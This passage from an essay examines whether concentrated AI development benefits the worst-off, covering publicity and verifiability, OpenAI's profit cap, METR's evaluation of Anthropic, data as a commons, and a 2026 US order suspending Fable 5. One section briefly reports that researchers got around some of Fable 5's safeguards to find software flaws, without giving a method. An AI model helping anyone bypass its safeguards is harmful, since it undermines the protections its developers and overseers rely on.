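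In a letter that month, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it. The pledge is good evidence that he is not simply trying to get as rich as possible, but weaker evidence about what the poor will receive. Critics of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, say that most signers have not yet followed through. Even if Anthropic's founders do follow through, they will presumably choose the causes, and they will keep control over what the company builds.

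The pledge would not remove bias either. The law students in Stark and Milyavsky's study favoured their own side even though they were arguing for a client and had no share in the award. A founder who plans to spend his fortune on curing diseases may be even more eager to believe that his company's success is good for the world.

The pledge also weakens the claim that founders need enormous rewards. If they will work just as hard while giving away 80 percent of their wealth, perhaps they would have done so under an 80 percent tax. The comparison is imperfect because donors, unlike taxpayers, choose the recipients and get the credit. But a defender of the industry cannot easily praise the founders' generosity and also insist that they would stop work if they kept less.

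Some executives also support taxes and rules that would cost their companies money. Amodei favours progressive taxation and mandatory testing. Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies, and OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund. Such support is stronger evidence of sincerity the more it costs the company. Suppose a tax would cost a company $10 billion, and the company's endorsement raises the chance of the tax becoming law by one in a thousand. The endorsement then costs the company $10 million on average, which it might easily recover in goodwill. A rule can also hurt smaller rivals more than the company that proposes it.

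Lobbying records from the weeks before a close vote would be better evidence, since by then a company's support could actually hurt its business. Burdens that a company accepts without waiting for a law would also be better evidence. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees is one example, provided Anthropic keeps it when an evaluation threatens to delay a profitable model.

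Critics of concentration have interests too. Several companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models stood to make money from them. Research groups and academics compete for grants, attention and influence. Loi and colleagues complain that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They recommend instead work such as assessing effects on people's rights and investigating local harms, which is the work AlgorithmWatch does. A scholar who has spent ten years criticising technology companies would find it awkward to learn that one of them had done more for the poor than any public programme. These stakes are tiny next to a founder's fortune, but a few dollars were enough to bias both sides in the motorcycle case.

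## The charge that the claims cannot be verified

If outsiders could check what AI companies say about the poor, it would matter much less that the companies profit when people believe them. Critics say nobody can check the central claim, that the worst-off will do better under concentrated development than under any feasible alternative. They are partly right. There are four obstacles to checking it, and companies could remove two of them fairly soon if they wanted to.

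### Four obstacles

*The benefits lie in the future.* Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and nothing that happens this year can show whether he is right. The answer will come eventually, but perhaps too late to be useful, because a society that waits ten years for it will have lived with the arrangement all that time. Forecasts of intermediate steps help because they can be checked sooner. Someone who expects a single-dose malaria vaccine to reach villages by 2036 should expect large human trials several years earlier, and can say so now.

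If AI development stays concentrated, nobody will observe what poor people would have received from ten developers or a public laboratory. On a smaller scale, researchers can often get around this problem with a comparison group, as in the Sierra Leone tutoring trial, but they cannot assign half the world a different AI industry. This obstacle is permanent, so researchers can at most narrow the range of plausible answers.

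*The companies hold the evidence.* OpenAI can tell far better than any outsider how many people use ChatGPT in Malawi and what it costs to serve them. Its executives have the best idea of which projects they would cancel if a tax took more of the profits. A company can remove this obstacle by publishing the figures or letting an auditor see them, and a legislature can require it to do so.

*Nobody states a measure or a deadline.* A promise of abundance with no amount, population or date is compatible with almost any outcome. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because it takes one sentence. A company may have an innocent reason for being vague, such as a fear that investors will sue over a missed target, but critics can still reasonably give the promise little weight.

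### The publicity condition

Philosophers were arguing about whether people must be able to check a rule of justice long before anyone applied the question to AI. Rawls held that principles of justice should serve as a public standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) divides this publicity condition into three tests:

- The principle must still work when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.
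- People must be able to tell what the principle requires of them. It has to be precise enough, and they have to be able to get the facts they need to apply it.
- People must be able to see how far others comply. A general picture is enough. We can tell from the state of the streets whether people drop much litter, even if we never find out who dropped it.

Rawls used this condition to explain why his principles distribute primary goods, such as income, rather than well-being. Nobody can accurately measure the well-being of millions of people, so citizens could not apply a principle that depended on it.

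In 1998 the philosopher Andrew Williams used the condition to criticise Cohen, who wanted talented people to consider the worst-off when they choose their work and not just obey the tax laws. Suppose an engineer leaves a public water company for a better-paid job in AI. To judge whether she acted justly, her neighbours would have to know which of the jobs open to her would help the worst-off most, how much self-interest Cohen allows her, and whether the water company's work was unusually unpleasant. She may not know all this herself. It would be much easier to check whether she had obeyed the tax laws. Williams concluded that we would often lack "a sufficiently precise public standard" for judging each other's behaviour.

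Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that justice can demand things nobody can state precisely. He pointed out that people in wartime Britain expected each other to "do their bit", though no one could say exactly how much that was. *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* defends a compromise in which Rawlsians restate the spirit of Cohen's demand as more specific public rules. For instance, a rule against accepting more than ten times the median wage would be much easier to check than a general duty to work hard for the poor.

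Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual defences of a publicity condition on moral theories fail altogether. Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, partly defends the Rawlsian side on different grounds, arguing that we owe some duties of justice only if others reciprocate. If so, being able to check also matters in practice, because an AI company that is willing to share its profits only if its rivals do has to be able to see whether they are sharing.

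The publicity condition applies indirectly to "concentration benefits the worst-off", because that is a factual claim and not a rule. If a society allows concentration because it benefits the worst-off, its citizens should be able to see whether it does. The claim easily passes the first test, since a company can announce it without making it false. It fails the second as executives usually state it, because they do not say who the worst-off are or what counts as a benefit, but they could specify both. The third is harder to pass, because citizens could see whether prices fell, whether companies paid their taxes and whether the incomes of the poorest rose, but not whether another arrangement would have done better.

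A strict version of the third test would also rule out the difference principle. Nobody can observe whether a country's tax code makes the worst-off as well off as possible, because that also depends on how they would have fared under tax codes the country never tried. Rawlsians therefore cannot hold AI companies to the strict version while excusing parliaments. A fairer standard would require both to publish their rules, evidence and reasoning so that other people can dispute them. Finance ministries often do this, at least in democracies, but AI companies mostly do not, usually because the evidence is private rather than because the question is impossible to answer.

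### How much trust concentration requires

People often have to decide before they can check, so it helps to know how much trust a decision needs. Suppose that dispersed development would give the worst-off 10. Concentrated development would give them 18 if the companies keep their promises and 4 if they do not. Let *p* be the chance that the companies keep them. By expected value, concentration is better for the worst-off if

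18*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 10.

This simplifies to 14*p* > 6, so *p* must be above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A defender of concentration therefore needs only slightly less than even odds, and does not have to show that the companies are especially trustworthy.

By contrast, a maximin rule that compares the worst possible outcomes rejects concentration even if there is a 99 percent chance that the companies will keep their word, because the worst outcome under concentration is 4 and dispersed development gives 10. Harsanyi ridiculed this kind of caution. The rule also differs from the difference principle, which concerns people's expected prospects, so a follower of Rawls could reasonably use the 43 percent figure.

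Prioritarians who apply their view to outcomes fall in between, because they give more weight to a loss that takes the worst-off down to 4 than to an equal gain above 10.

| How we weigh the outcomes | Chance of kept promises needed |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 43% |
| Mild priority to the worse off (square roots) | 52% |
| Stronger priority (logarithms) | 61% |
| Maximin over outcomes | 100% |

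The threshold also depends on how bad a broken promise would be. If it would leave the worst-off with 8 instead of 4, expected value requires only a 20 percent chance that the companies keep their promises. If it would leave them with −10, the required chance rises to 71 percent.

This gives sincere defenders of concentration a reason to welcome inspection. If inspectors would notice a broken promise after a few years and society could then change course, so that the worst-off ended up with 8, society would not have to trust the companies nearly as much to begin with. But inspection has this effect only if society can still change course, and a government that depends on a few companies for its defence and public services may find that difficult.

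### Who should bear the burden of proof

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, proposes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The case for taking such a risk should include the costs to the rest of society and examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and independent people should review it. The benefits should also exceed the costs by a wide margin, in case the calculations are wrong. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but 10 times might be.

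His main concern is catastrophe, but we can apply the rule to the worked example. Compared with dispersed development, concentration gives the worst-off 8 more if the companies keep their promises and 6 less if they do not. For the expected gain to be ten times the expected loss, the companies must be about 88 percent likely to keep their promises. With a margin of 1.1, they need only be about 45 percent likely to do so. Someone who accepts Saunders's larger margin therefore needs roughly twice as much confidence in the companies as someone who only compares averages.

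Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence about danger. Mathematical proof is best, followed by precise theory and by safety arguments that scientists broadly accept and have tested. An argument that no independent person has examined ranks near the bottom, above only "vibes". Most public statements about AI and the poor would rank near the bottom of a similar list for benefits. Amodei's essay would rank somewhat higher, because he gives mechanisms that others can examine.

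A tenfold margin is probably too demanding as a general rule. Few large reforms could meet it, and many that fall short have helped the poor. Saunders says he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction, which he thinks is right when failures are irreversible. But when a child dies because a medicine came late, that is irreversible too. It is also unclear who is imposing the risk. A company imposes risk by building a powerful model, but a government also does if it breaks up the company and this delays the medicine.

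It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof. People who want a poor person to accept a gamble, and who will be rich whatever happens, should have to show more than people who share the loss. Whoever holds the evidence on a point should also have to produce it, because they can do so more easily than anyone else. An AI company should therefore have to support claims about its own prices, users and investment. A critic who proposes a public laboratory should have to show that it could attract researchers and do useful work.

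### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a promise about sharing profits that was precise enough to check. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by its original nonprofit, to raise money from investors. In the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later rounds. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. If a first-round investor's $10 million stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $4 billion.

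In May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that it would replace this system with ordinary shares. It explained that capping profits had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate the industry, but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies".

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 and described the result in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also held a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. It planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The attorneys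 general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and did not oppose it.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and staff could have received a total of $1 trillion before reaching their caps (an invented figure). Excluding the warrant and any later share issues, the nonprofit's share would be as follows.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
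|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit does better under the new structure if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it is worth $10 trillion. The warrant would narrow that gap. OpenAI did not state the total of the caps in any of the three announcements, so readers cannot work out the actual break-even point from them.

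A defender can fairly say that OpenAI replaced an uncertain benefit with a large and immediate one, with oversight from two state governments. A critic can reply that the old promise would have been worth most if AI produced the almost unimaginable wealth that AI executives talk about, and that OpenAI withdrew it before that could happen. Both can make their case because OpenAI had stated a number. But OpenAI was still able to change that number, which is why proposals such as the Windfall Clause aim to make such promises legally binding.

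The caps also never guaranteed anything to the worst-off. They determined how much money would go to a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, and the nonprofit's directors would decide how to spend it. The Foundation's shares don't guarantee the worst-off anything either, for the same reason. One changed promise is too little evidence to estimate *p*, though it should make people wary of treating a company's present structure as permanent.

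### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company that will not publish its evidence can let outsiders see it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them share their conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

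The first large test of this approach was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the process. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and let it interview researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline particular requests.

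Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One measure, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave 1.1 to 2.9. News reports left out much of this uncertainty as the story spread. In its summary line, AP (2026) said only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

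The access did let outsiders correct the company. In the public version of its August risk report, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's data that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had already judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

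Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company and see the full version.

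Secrecy of this kind can be compatible with publicity at a more general level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses government agencies that refuse to confirm whether a document exists. A rule allowing this can be acceptable if the public has debated the grounds for refusal and someone checks how the agency uses them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly meets that standard. Anthropic gave its reason for removing material, and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was removed. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and the public had no part in choosing the grounds for removal.

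METR's assessment provides no direct evidence about benefits to the poor. Faster research could bring a malaria vaccine sooner, but it could also widen the gap between rich countries that adopt AI quickly and poor ones that adopt it ten years later. To learn which is happening, an evaluator would need different data, such as who uses a company's models in each country, what they pay and what they use them for. The case for redacting such data would also be weaker, because the number of free users in Malawi, for example, might help a rival's sales team but would not help the rival train a better model.

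METR's experience suggests that such an evaluator should measure results as well as ask for opinions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the computers. Similarly, a shopkeeper in Nairobi may find an AI adviser very helpful and still earn no more.

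### Uncertainty about dispersed development

Defenders of concentration can reply that their critics are guessing too. Nobody has seen ten equal developers compete at the frontier, or a public laboratory share a frontier model with the world. Forethought is itself unsure of its case against a single Western project. For the worst-off under dispersed development, the trust calculation used a figure of exactly 10, which nobody can justify with that much confidence.

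This reply defeats the maximin argument. Suppose dispersed development has an even chance of giving the worst-off 17 or 3, for instance because a race between many developers might end badly. The average is still 10, but the worst outcome is now 3, lower than the 4 that the worst-off get when concentrated companies break their promises. Maximin now favors concentration, however dishonest the companies are. Maximin is a poor guide when every option has a bad possible outcome, because a single such outcome can reverse its recommendation.

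The reply does not change the expected-value calculation, in which the companies still need a 43 percent chance of keeping their promises. It also does not prove the strong claim. If nobody knows which arrangement would be best for the worst-off, defenders of concentration should stop saying that concentration would be.

The two kinds of prediction also differ in how easily they can be corrected. When several companies sell similar models, customers can compare their prices, and a broken promise by one company is easier to notice if another has kept the same promise. Neither comparison is possible with a single developer. But dispersal also involves an irreversible step if it includes releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

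### Claims that could be tested

A company that wants to be believed could replace a general promise with claims about access, prices and incomes. Each claim needs a date and a result that the company would accept as a failure.

| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is reaching the poor | Share of the poorest fifth in low-income countries who used an AI system in the past month | After three years, use has grown only among richer people |
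| The poor can afford it | Cost of a fixed set of tasks in a local language, including mobile data, as a share of a poor household's income | The cost falls for companies in rich countries but not for that household |
| The poor are better off | Real income or consumption of each tenth of households | The poorest tenth gains nothing compared with similar people who lack the service |

Some of the data already exist. Microsoft estimates AI use by country, but a national figure can rise just because students and office workers in the capital use it more, so the survey would also have to record income. Prices are the easiest to check, since anyone can buy the service. Incomes are the hardest, because many poor countries carry out a full household survey only every few years, and incomes may rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a good harvest.

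A company could separate the effect of a free AI service from that of the harvest by introducing the service in some districts a year before others and choosing the districts by lottery. Suppose that yearly consumption in the poorest tenth rises from $500 to $530 in the early districts and from $500 to $520 in the others. The service then accounts for about $10 of the $30 increase per person in the early districts. A large enough trial of this kind could establish whether poor people gain from the service, but not that a public laboratory would have offered them a worse one.

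Dated claims would also help outsiders estimate how often a company keeps its promises. Suppose a company makes 20 such claims and gives each an 80 percent chance of coming true. If its estimates are accurate, about 16 will. If only 6 do, outsiders should put the chance that it keeps its next promise nearer to 30 percent than 80, which is too low for concentration to be the better choice in the worked example. Somebody else should choose the targets, though, because a company that sets its own can meet them all by promising very little.

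## Objections that benefits do not answer

Some objections to an AI company are about entitlement or power, so proof that the company helps the worst-off does not answer them. Suppose every prediction the company made about helping the poor came true by the date it gave. A novelist whose books it had used as training data could still say that it owed her money, and a voter could still object that its owners had far more influence over the government than she did. Both could accept that the worst-off had gained.

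### Training data as a commons

Furendal develops the complaint about entitlement. AI models would be much less capable without the text, images and records of behaviour that companies gathered from the internet. For some of this material, a company could answer the complaint by finding the creator and paying for an ordinary licence. One such creator is the digital artist Greg Rutkowski. He had posted many fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually useful for training, and by 2022 image generators were often imitating his style. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, although the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use.

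Most people are not in Rutkowski's position, because one person's forum posts are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with those of millions of others. Furendal notes that people who sell their data through firms set up for the purpose mostly earn $5 to $15 a month. Consent is also a problem. Programmers had answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008, and its owners later sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the owners pointed to terms of service that made the answers company property. The contributors could fairly reply that many of them accepted those terms before most people had heard of training data.

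Furendal therefore suggests treating data as a commons, a resource that everyone owns jointly. A model draws on all of digitised human culture, including the work of people who died before computers existed, and its engineers rely on methods that earlier generations worked out. On this view, AI companies resemble the landlords who once fenced off common land. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that private ownership of land created a debt to everyone who had lost access to it, and proposed paying each person a sum at 21. Philippe Van Parijs, a leading defender of basic income, similarly describes the taxes that would fund it as fees that producers pay for using a common inheritance.

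If Furendal is right, the companies owe this debt whether or not their products help anyone. A farmer who grazes his cows on the village common owes the village rent even if he sells the villagers cheap milk, and he cannot decide on his own that the milk counts as rent.

### Has anyone lost anything?

The obvious reply is that AI companies have not stopped anyone else from using the data. Data are non-rival, so a company can copy the whole internet and leave just as much for everyone else, which is not true of a cow grazing on shared pasture. Furendal has an imagined sceptic compare data to a stream, where a company that builds a hydroelectric plant owns the electricity but the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another.

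The sceptic also appeals to John Locke, who held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. AI companies contribute such labour when they clean and label data and pay people to rate a model's answers for training. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, whom defenders of this view often cite, doubted the labour argument. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea thereby owns the sea. He relied more on a condition Locke had attached, which he read to mean that taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Most people whose posts helped to train a model would find it hard to show such a loss. Even an illustrator who loses work to an image generator might have no claim, because Nozick said the condition does not protect sellers from new competitors.

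Furendal answers that the companies took the data under conditions that will not return. Early developers could collect abundant human writing cheaply, while latecomers find websites that charge for access and a growing number of pages written by AI. If chatbots also take readers away from news sites, those sites will employ fewer journalists, and the commons will stop growing.

Part of this answer now looks weaker. In 2024, Furendal cited reports that the leading companies had used up most good human text, and research suggesting that models trained on other models' output degrade. Models have improved greatly since then, and the leading companies' competitors are only months behind, so the early developers do not seem to have locked everyone else out. His claim that AI harms the supply of new human writing looks stronger. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online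 Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese forums whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Many programmers presumably left because they preferred the chatbot, but anyone who still relied on the forum was worse off, and that kind of loss might count under Nozick's condition.

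### What the public would be owed

Furendal concludes that if the public owns the data, the companies owe the public fair compensation, but that a tax funding a basic income or capital grants might be enough. The companies could keep their present owners, because a right to be paid for the data does not include a right to control the companies that use it.

The debt also isn't owed to the worst-off in particular. Suppose AI companies made $100 billion in profit and owed a fifth of it for their use of the commons. Equal shares would give each of the world's eight billion people $2.50, rich or poor. The difference principle, applied globally, would favour giving the whole $20 billion to the worst-off, or $25 to each person in the poorest tenth. If shares depended on how much data each person had contributed, a Malawian farmer who had never been online would get nothing, while an American with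 twenty years of social media posts would get a relatively large share. Furendal's version avoids that last result because it bases the right to a share on joint ownership, not authorship. But it makes a purely national payment hard to justify, since the text came from all over the world.

Nozick offers some support for giving priority to the poor. He thought that holdings are just only if people acquired them justly, and that past injustices require a remedy. He suggested that when nobody can work out who lost what, a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, because victims of injustice and their descendants are likely to be in it. A libertarian who believes that AI companies took data wrongfully could therefore accept something like the difference principle as a remedy, though not as a permanent rule.

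### Why Rawls put liberty first

Rawls's theory supports the voter's complaint more firmly, because he ranked equal basic liberties above the difference principle. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know their own religion or convictions, and Rawls thought they would not risk the freedom to live by them for a higher income. He also thought that self-respect in a just society depends on everyone being publicly recognised as an equal citizen, and that money cannot replace this recognition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that a self-interested person might well give up some political liberty for a large enough material gain. Rawls later based his case less on self-interest and more on an ideal of citizens as free and equal.

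For most liberties, Rawls asked only that everyone have the same rights in law. For the political liberties he also required *fair value*, meaning that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing the government or winning office, however rich or poor they are. He singled these liberties out because political influence is relative. If my rich neighbour builds a church, I can worship as freely as before, but her campaign donations make mine count for less.

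Suppose, very crudely, that influence over a tax bill is proportional to money spent on lobbying, and that the owners of AI companies spend $10 million while everyone else together spends $10 million. AI then makes the whole country richer. Everyone else now spends $20 million, but the owners spend $180 million. Everyone else is better off, but their share of the influence has fallen from half to a tenth. A larger dividend would restore their influence only if it also raised their share of the spending.

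Rawls favoured public funding of elections and limits on donations, but he did not think such rules were enough while a few people owned most of the economy. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) he rejected welfare-state capitalism, which many readers had assumed he was defending. That system allows a small group to own nearly all the productive assets while the state guarantees everyone a decent minimum. Rawls objected that those owners would control the economy and much of political life. He preferred a *property-owning democracy*, a term he took from the economist James Meade, which spreads capital and education widely from the start so that the state has less to redistribute afterwards. He also accepted a liberal form of socialism in which firms compete in free markets but capital is not privately owned.

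AI executives who promise everyone an income while the present owners keep the companies are describing something very like welfare-state capitalism. In the earlier example, the worst-off had 18 under concentrated development with binding sharing. It would matter to Rawls whether they received this as monthly payments from the owners or as voting shares, because the two could be worth the same amount and leave people with very different amounts of power. AI also makes his preferred system harder to achieve, because education was half of his remedy and a degree is a poor substitute for capital if a machine can do the graduate's job.

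### Political power without economic leverage

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) raises a related worry about democracy, which he argues ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. Governments depend on people to work and pay taxes, and workers can refuse. If AI takes over the work, ordinary citizens lose that leverage, and a small group could control policy through its wealth, without force. Amodei fears that this has already begun.

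Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, whose wealth was about 2 percent of the country's yearly output. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a total value of $30 trillion, which would produce personal fortunes well into the trillions. Each trillion would be more than 3 percent of current American yearly output.

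These percentages compare a stock of wealth with a year's production, so they do not mean that Rockefeller controlled a fiftieth of the economy. His career also shows that a democracy can act against such a fortune. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of his company, Standard Oil. The ruling dispersed control of the industry without dispersing his wealth, which grew as the shares of the successor companies rose. But the government that brought the case answered to voters whose labour the economy still needed.

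Oil-producing states provide some evidence of what happens when a government does not need its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that dependence on oil exports tended to go with less democratic government, partly because rulers with oil money could tax citizens lightly and buy their support. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So citizens' loss of economic leverage may be most dangerous where institutions are already weak, though no country has experienced it on the scale Amodei describes.

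Amodei thinks AI companies should argue about policy without aligning themselves politically with whoever governs. He also recommends progressive taxation and philanthropy, and writes that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He gives much more detail about how they might give away their wealth than about how they might give away their power.

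Furendal doubts that redistribution can solve this problem. Companies can lobby, but they can also influence legislation without doing so. If a legislature expects an AI company to move its data centres abroad after a tax rise, it may never propose the tax. Sharing the profits leaves this power in place, and a sufficiently powerful company could also weaken the regulations meant to restrain it. Furendal adds that automation threatens the welfare state's main source of money, because neither an unemployed worker nor the machine that replaced her pays income tax. He concludes that the case for collective ownership is strongest when it rests on this threat to just and democratic institutions. Unlike the commons argument, which justifies payment, this argument concerns who makes the decisions, and public owners could take part before a decision is final.

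A legislature strong enough to take over part of an AI company is probably also strong enough to tax and regulate it, so if it waits until it can no longer regulate the company, it will also be too weak to change who owns it. Furendal's argument therefore works best as a reason to act early, while the companies still need public support. But acting early relies on a prediction about how powerful they will become, and if that prediction is wrong, the legislature may slow useful work unnecessarily.

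### Depending on a benefactor

Rawls was mainly concerned with citizens' influence over their own government. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of *domination* also applies to people who live under a private benefactor or a foreign power. One person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices at will and he has no control over whether she does. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave is unfree, because he can live as he likes only while the master allows it, and he has good reason to flatter him. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this view to AI because it explains how power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it. The paper also warns that countries acting separately have difficulty holding multinational technology companies to account.

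Not every gift creates domination. A neighbour who gives me apples and then stops has not interfered with me. But Pettit counted it as interference when a pharmacist refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. The difference seems to depend on whether people need the thing and can get it elsewhere. Someone who plans her holidays with a free chatbot has little to fear from the company that runs it, but a rural clinic that has replaced its only diagnostician with an AI model is in a much weaker position.

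*Digital Domination* quotes three remedies that Pettit proposed: protecting the weak from the powerful, regulating what the powerful may do, and giving the weak resources of their own. For the clinic, these could mean a contract that guarantees a year's notice, a law that limits when anyone may cut off access, and a computer that can run an open-weight model.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is concerned with how people regard one another as well as with who has power. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) she argues that egalitarians should aim at a society whose members relate to each other as equals, and criticises theories that treat equality as compensation for bad luck. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends out cheques with letters telling the recipients they are being paid because they are ugly or untalented. The recipients would be richer, but the letters would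 insult them. An AI dividend could similarly tell a recipient that a machine now does everything she can do and that its owners will support her out of charity.

A dividend that no company or government could cancel might satisfy Pettit, at least as far as the money goes, but Anderson could still object if its recipients had no say in common affairs and everyone regarded them as useless. Furendal's preference for ownership partly meets her concern. He argues that if citizens held shares, they would be collecting what was theirs as part owners, and nobody could fairly treat them as parasites on the people who build AI.

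### The American order of June 2026

The order that suspended foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how suddenly access to frontier AI can end. Anthropic received it on 12 June, three days after releasing the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and cited national security without giving details.

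Americans also lost access under the order, which many Europeans saw as a cut-off aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, disagree about why the government put the company under export controls. Anthropic says the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The company says weaker models could find the same flaws. Michael says Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned that users could bypass its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael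 says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for some American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Foreign users therefore keep their access only as long as the department allows it. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the European Union asked for a guarantee of future access and did not get even an informal one. In October Michael was still calling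 export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

Reiners nevertheless thinks European fears of a "kill switch" were overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response with the only tool available, and points out that Washington could pressure its allies without making its most profitable companies turn customers away. This is persuasive if what matters is the expected loss. Even with a one in twenty chance each year of another three-week interruption, users would lose only about one day a year on average. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued similarly against Pettit that a power someone is very unlikely to use takes away little freedom.

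People who depend on a service that can be withdrawn change their behaviour even if nobody withdraws it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the embargo strengthened other governments' ambitions to have AI of their own. A hospital with a backup system pays for it every year, whether or not the backup is ever needed. Large economies can afford such precautions. The European Union and Canada, Reiners reports, are considering acting together to strengthen their bargaining position, but Malawi has much less to bargain with.

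*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a more practical test than whether interference is possible. It finds concentrated power most troubling when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers received no detailed reasons for the order and took no part in the talks that ended it. They could still switch to a rival provider or use Anthropic's older models, but how much that helped depended on whether they needed what only the newest models could do.

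### Power in public hands

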